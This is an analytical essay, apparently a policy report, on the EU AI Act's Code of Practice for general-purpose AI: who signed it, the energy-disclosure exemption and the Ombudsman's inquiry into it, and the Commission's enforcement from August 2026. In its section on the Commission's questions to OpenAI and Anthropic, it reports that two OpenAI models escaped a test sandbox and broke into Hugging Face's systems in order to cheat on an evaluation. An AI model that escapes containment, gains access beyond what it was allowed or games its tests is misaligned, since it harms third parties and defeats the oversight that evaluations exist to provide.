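In June 2025, shortly before the final text appeared, Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some people in the EU had made Big Tech's signatures the "currency" of the code's success because they wanted to look friendly to innovation and calm relations with the United States. They said this let companies use the possibility of not signing to weaken the text. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission had misjudged its position, since the code was supposed to help companies comply with a law they had to follow anyway if they wanted access to the European market.

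They gave several reasons why the Commission could be firm. The alternative to the code would take a company extensive effort. Companies have also called rules impossible before and then complied with them. The article gives the example of Google, which first said it could not handle requests under the "right to be forgotten" and now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. The Commission could also adopt the code without the companies' signatures, perhaps in a stricter version.

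The last point was a fair reading of the options at the time, although in July 2026 the legislators removed the power to give a code general validity. But Nemitz and Oueslati overstated the fallback when they wrote that the Commission would have to propose alternative rules if Big Tech stayed out. Article 56 allowed such rules in certain cases but did not require them.

They also warned that American courts could treat a failure to implement the code as negligence and award punitive damages. That would make refusing to sign riskier, but they cite no case, and US judges do not have to treat a voluntary European code as the standard of care. A company that carried out all the safety measures would also have a good defence even if it had not signed, while signing would not give a good defence to a company that ignored them.

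A strict code would arguably protect nobody if no leading developer followed it, and the AI Office would have to assess a different method from each company. The period from August 2025 to August 2026, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them, gives this argument some support. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), most of the relevant providers had signed the code and were carrying it out, and the AI Office received information from providers and held technical discussions with them throughout that year. The Office would presumably have learned less if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all refused to sign.

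The reply is a reason to want signatures from the few companies with the most advanced models, but not to want every company's signature or to accept whatever terms a company demands. It is also weaker now than in 2025, because since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models from any provider, so it depends less on companies' goodwill. Even an unsigned code would have some use as a standard for judging what companies do on their own.

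I would expect the two sides to agree on more than they seem to.

Both could accept a measure based on how many developers of the most advanced models have signed and how much the code requires of them.

### The 2026 code on AI-generated content

A useful comparison is the newer Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content (the marking code), which helps companies meet their duties under Article 50 of the AI Act to mark and label content made with AI. Independent experts again wrote the text, and the Commission and the AI Board judged it adequate. One section is for providers of generative AI systems, who must make the systems' output detectable by machines. The other is for deployers, the organisations that use such systems, who must label deepfakes and some other content.

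The AI Office invited signatures in June 2026. Its first list named more than 180 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed. Of these, 103 signed the providers' section and 219 signed the deployers' section (European Commission, 2026), so 56 signed both.

The marking code is open to many more organisations than the AI code, so having twelve times as many signatories doesn't make it twelve times as successful. Only companies that provide general-purpose models can sign the AI code, whereas almost any organisation that publishes AI-generated material can sign the deployers' section of the marking code. That section's signatories include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors, which had criticised the disinformation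 code in 2021. The providers' section is also open to firms that sell marking and detection tools.

Of the 21 full signatories of the AI code, 11 have also signed the marking code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The November list did not include Amazon, IBM or xAI. It included Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, but none of the large Chinese model developers.

Google again signed while objecting. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) warned that more regulatory complexity could work against Europe's aim of simplification while the technology was still developing. She also feared that overlapping labels and legal notices would confuse the people they were meant to help. Google had less to lose from this code than from many others because it already had its own watermarking technology, SynthID, which it was promoting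 to other companies. Google signed despite objecting in both 2025 and 2026, which suggests that a company's complaints about a code are not a reliable sign that it will refuse to sign.

After signing, at least one company, Anthropic, began attaching machine-readable marks to Claude's text and images for users worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (2026). The signature may have mattered less than the law, which was about to require such marks in the EU anyway.

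Meta signed too. The Italian commentary *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) concludes that Meta, which had opposed European rules on ideological grounds, had evidently come to see the European approach as intelligent. A simpler explanation is that this code was easier for Meta to follow and riskier to refuse. Marking content is a much narrower task than assessing the dangers of a frontier model, and Article 50 describes it fairly specifically, so the experts had less room to go beyond the law. The duty became enforceable within days of Meta's signature, whereas in July 2025 the Commission's power to fine model providers was still a year away.

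Meta does accept some voluntary safety commitments. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that both Meta and xAI signed a White House pledge in September 2026 that covers independent audits and internal controls. Signing may have earned them goodwill from the US government, and because the pledge is self-regulatory, they took on less legal risk than signatories of the AI code do.

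## Can the AI code be corrected or enforced once it is written?

The Commission has no simple way to correct one clause of the AI code, but it can enforce the AI Act. When a member of the European Parliament complained that the code let companies leave out a figure the Act requires, the Commission answered that it could only judge the code as a whole. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine model providers. By late November it had sent providers formal requests for information and questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and campaigners were urging it to go further. Outsiders still can't tell how well signatories follow the Safety and Security chapter, because most of the evidence goes only to the AI Office.

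### What the adequacy assessment examined

The adequacy assessment covered the code's text, not companies' conduct. The code needed commitments that would fulfil each duty in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, such as documenting a model or reporting serious incidents. The Commission published its favourable opinion on 1 August, 22 days after the code and one day before the duties began to apply, so no company had a record of compliance to examine.

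An assessor can apply this test loosely or strictly. The Act requires providers to document how much energy a model consumes, and the code's documentation form has a field for it, so on a loose reading the code covers the duty. A strict assessor would ask whether a company that followed the form's instructions exactly would also have obeyed the law, and the energy field may fail that test.

By then, the Commission had little room to judge the code strictly. Rejecting it would have meant writing common rules while the duties already applied and companies had nothing to follow. A defect in one field of a form was unlikely to justify that. The Commission also accepted a larger gap, the lack of performance indicators.

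### The energy field

The Act requires providers to document the "known or estimated" energy consumption of their models, so a provider without exact measurements can give an estimate. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the provider can base this estimate on the computing resources it used.

The code's form covers the energy used in training and, where applicable, in running the model for users. But the Green Software Foundation points out that a provider may claim an exemption if it lacks "critical information from compute or hardware provider". The foundation calls this a loophole that could undermine the disclosure rules.

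In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a developer rents 5,000 chips from a cloud company for 60 days, and the company won't reveal how much electricity they used. If each chip is rated at 700 watts, the developer can multiply 5,000 chips by 0.7 kilowatts and 1,440 hours to get about 5,000 megawatt-hours before cooling. This rough figure seems to be the kind of estimate the Act calls for. Under the code, the developer might instead argue that the cloud company's meter readings were critical and leave the field empty.

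How much the exemption matters depends on what counts as critical. If it covers only developers that can't make even a rough estimate, it will rarely apply, since most developers know how many chips they rented and for how long. If it covers any developer whose supplier refuses to share data, it could apply to many of the companies that rent computing power. A company that owns its data centres would find it much harder to use.

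The Commission has a practical argument for leniency. Irina Orssich, its head of sector for AI policy, said in November 2024 that AI's effect on energy use had come up when lawmakers negotiated the Act, but "it was hardly possible to measure it", according to Euronews. That difficulty is a good reason for the Act to accept estimates, but a weaker reason for the code to excuse a company from making them.

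The documentation is for the AI Office, so the exemption mainly affects what officials can learn. Neither text would give the public a figure for each model.

### Lagodinsky's complaint

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who had followed the AI Act throughout the legislative process, wrote to Henna Virkkunen on 29 July 2025 to object to the exemption (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). He described it as a last-minute addition that defied the legal text, and he asked the Commission to fix it in the adequacy assessment. The Commission issued its favourable opinion three days later.

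By the end of October he had complained to the European Ombudsman. According to Bertuzzi's *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (2025), he argued that the exemption violated the binding text of the Act and made its transparency duties unenforceable. The Commission had told him that its role was to decide whether the code as a whole was adequate, not to amend it.

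The Commission's position has some merit. Independent chairs wrote the code, and companies signed the version they had read. If officials had rewritten a clause after publication, some signatories would have been committed to words they had never accepted.

The Commission can't rewrite a clause, but it can still declare that the clause falls short of the law. To decide whether the code covers every duty, it would probably have to examine the duties one by one anyway. It already treats the code as divisible by letting companies sign single chapters. It could presumably have called the code adequate except for the energy exemption, and told signatories to estimate their energy consumption as the Act requires.

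### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* records that Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, opened case 3162/2025/MIK on 19 February 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, she asked the Commission to do three things:

- respond to the specific concerns about energy reporting;
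- clarify its view that it had no power to assess individual elements of the code;
- explain how it would decide whether to give the code general validity through an implementing act.

She wanted a first meeting by 20 March.

While the inquiry was open, the Commission worked on the measurement problem that Orssich had described. In April it asked AI developers to contribute to a study of energy consumption by 15 May (MLex, *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption*, 2026). The study may lead to a common way of measuring energy use and to an energy and emissions label for AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

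Anjinho closed the case on 8 October 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) presented the outcome as encouragement to the Commission. The Ombudsman can't order an EU institution to change a decision, so the exemption stays in the code unless the Commission or the code's participants act.

The Commission could deal with much of the problem without reopening the code. Article 53(5) of the AI Act lets it set binding methods for measuring and calculating what providers must document, including energy use. If such a method estimated consumption from the number and type of chips, few companies could still claim to lack the information. The 2026 study would be a natural basis for one.

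The AI Office can also ask a signatory directly for the missing figure. The code creates no presumption of compliance, so its exemption doesn't cancel the duty in the Act. But the company could fairly reply that it completed a form the Commission had declared adequate. I think a request for an estimate is much more likely than a fine.

### The end of general validity, and other ways to change the code

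Lagodinsky had also suggested that the Commission approve the code by implementing act, so that it would apply uniformly across the EU. Approving the code unchanged could have made the exemption, his main complaint, harder to remove, so the suggestion made sense only if the Commission corrected the energy field first.

By the time Anjinho closed her inquiry, the Digital Omnibus on AI had removed the Commission's power to grant the AI code general validity. The Commission had never used that power, so the code has always been voluntary. Most of the Omnibus concerns other matters, including later deadlines and simpler duties for smaller organisations, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes.

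Under Article 56, the AI Office is supposed to encourage the review of codes, particularly as technical standards emerge. The Commission does not appear to have published a revised AI code or a date for one. A company that accepted the 2025 text could refuse to sign a stricter one, which gives the code's supporters a reason to leave small defects alone.

Interpreting the code is quicker than revising it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, examines Commitment 8, which requires a company to decide who inside it is responsible for systemic risks. The study distinguishes between overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the management works. It draws on legal analysis and on practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives companies a detailed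 checklist.

A checklist like this can make a vague commitment easier to follow and to enforce. For instance, a company that had not named anyone to provide assurance would find it harder to claim that the wording was unclear. Interpretation is less help where a clause is clear but too weak, and it cannot restore the dataset checks that the chairs deleted.

### Enforcement since August 2026

According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the Commission gained the power on 2 August to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, as well as to impose fines. Under Article 93 it can also request that a company reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

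The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that each bore the title "Simple request for information" but was less simple than that suggests. He is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, and he found the AI Office "very cooperative" before enforcement began. The requests showed that officials now expected companies to have:

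- checked whether their models count as general-purpose models and whether they pose systemic risk;
- prepared the necessary documents;
- appointed a representative;
- signed the code, or complied with its three chapters in another way.

Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

The AI Office also opened channels for information that doesn't come from the providers. Mätzler mentions a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool, and a reporting channel for companies that build products on the models. The Office appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

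Cases can take years, and the Commission has proposed rules to keep them from expiring. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that under a draft from October 2026, any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a total of ten years. If a company broke the Act in December 2026 and the Commission took one of those steps in December 2029, the limit would move from 2031 to 2034. Further steps could extend it to 2036 at the latest. The draft would also give companies access to the case file only through outside advisers.

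### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The new powers arrived days after an unusually serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a secure test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to Stan, the models did this to cheat on the evaluation they were taking, and it was the first documented case of its kind.

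The Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents. According to the news outlet Rapporteur, as summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), officials asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. They also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

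One might have expected the companies' own reports to answer some of these questions. The code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and a model hacking another company would seem to qualify. The Commission may have had those reports and wanted more detail, or it may have been asking about events that the companies had not classed as serious. The second would be more worrying, because a reporting duty doesn't help much if the company can decide that nothing reportable happened.

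The question about monitoring may be the most important, because a company that can't follow what its model is doing can't give the AI Office a reliable account of it, however honest its staff are.

### Has signing made a difference?

The Commission promises signatories more trust, but no public evidence yet shows that it has treated a signatory more leniently than a company that refused to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the whole code and still faced detailed questions. This is weak evidence that signatories and non-signatories are treated equally, because the incidents involved these two companies, which made them the obvious ones to question.

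Mätzler's account suggests that the code also matters for companies that never signed it. The Act requires a non-signatory to show that it meets the law by other adequate means. Mätzler describes a slightly different expectation, that it comply with the code's three chapters in another way. If officials think this way, they are using the code as a checklist for Meta as well, and Meta has gained less by refusing to sign than it might have hoped. But this is one lawyer's description, and he may have been using the chapters as shorthand for the legal duties.

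If a signatory and a non-signatory did much the same thing, the Commission would have to decide whether signing the code should reduce a fine, and explain why.

### Have signatories followed the Safety and Security chapter?

There is little public evidence on whether signatories are carrying out the code. The Commission says most of them are, and it is well placed to know because it receives their documents. But a statement about the group doesn't show which company carried out which measure.

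Readers can compare published safety frameworks, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, with the code's safety chapter and see, for example, whether they cover all four mandatory risks. This shows whether a company has a suitable policy, but not whether it followed the policy when a release date was near. The chairs had dropped the separate check on that point from the third draft.

No one appears to have published a systematic outside review of the signatories' frameworks against the final chapter. Such a review would be difficult because the code doesn't require full public reports like those Botan and Meyer graded for the disinformation code. The AI Act also has no equivalent of the DSA's yearly audits.

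The Hugging Face incident doesn't prove that OpenAI broke a commitment, because the chapter requires companies to assess and reduce risks, not to guarantee that nothing goes wrong. But the incident combined loss of control and cyberattacks, two of the four risks that every signatory of the chapter must assess. OpenAI's documents should therefore show whether it had considered an escape of this kind, what it had done to prevent one, and what it changed afterwards. Outside the company, only the AI Office can check this.

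### Can the AI Office check what companies declare?

In November 2026 three non-profit groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament joined them, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the letter argues that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. It calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, and for the Commission to follow its information requests with stronger measures where necessary, up to fines and removal from the market.

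The criticism is accurate about where the process starts. At each stage a company supplies the first answer:

| Question | Who answers first | How the AI Office can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the model powerful enough for Article 55 to apply? | The provider, from its own figure for training compute | Request records, or designate the model itself |
| Which systemic risks does it pose, and are they acceptable? | The provider, in its Model Report | Evaluate the model |
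| Has a serious incident happened? | The provider, in an incident report | Whistleblowers, complaints, press reports and direct questions |

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, so a small difference in one reported number can decide whether the presumption applies. For example, suppose a hypothetical company trains a model for 30 days on 10,000 chips. If each chip averages 400 trillion calculations a second, the total is about 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. If the company reports an average of 380 trillion, the total falls to about 0.98 × 10²⁵, which is under it. An official would need the company's own records to tell which figure was right.

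This matters mostly for models near the threshold. The leading models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are clearly above it, so what these companies declare about their test results is more important. A company chooses many of the tests, runs them and describes what it found. The code also requires outside evaluators, which offers some protection, but it allows exceptions.

The European Union replies that the law is strong enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of massive fines or even bans, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). This is a fair description of the powers. A declaration to the AI Office also carries more weight than a press release, because a false one can lead to a fine. Tax authorities rely on self-declarations too, and this works tolerably well as long as enough people expect an inspection.

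Whether AI companies expect enforcement depends on staff as much as on law. According to Stan, the evaluation unit has 36 people, fewer than two for each of the 22 companies that have signed all or part of the code. The unit can concentrate on the few companies with the most advanced models, though, and the Commission may appoint outside experts to do evaluations. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that effective oversight needs deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments currently struggle to provide. Two of its three authors work for The Future Society, so the paper and the open letter are not independent of each other.

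The same paper also credits the code with requiring extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks, while finding that the malicious misuse of AI agents gets relatively little attention in the AI Act itself. If that is right, the AI Office's main difficulty is finding out whether companies do what the code requires, more than the code's wording.

Inspections matter more than the size of the maximum fine, as a rough calculation shows. A hypothetical company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined at most €300 million. If the company thinks it has a 5% chance of being caught and fined the full amount, the expected cost of cheating is €15 million, which may be less than the cost of delaying a release. At a 20% chance, the expected cost is €60 million. The Commission can't raise the maximum without a new law, but it can raise the chance of detection by hiring more evaluators.

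*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement, and reports Virkkunen's promise that the EU will keep enforcing its rules. Four months is a short time to judge enforcement. The Commission took nearly two years to fine X after opening proceedings under the DSA, and evaluating a frontier model is probably harder than inspecting an advertising archive. But several new models may appear during a case that long, and the AI Office would then be ruling on safeguards for a model that few people still use.
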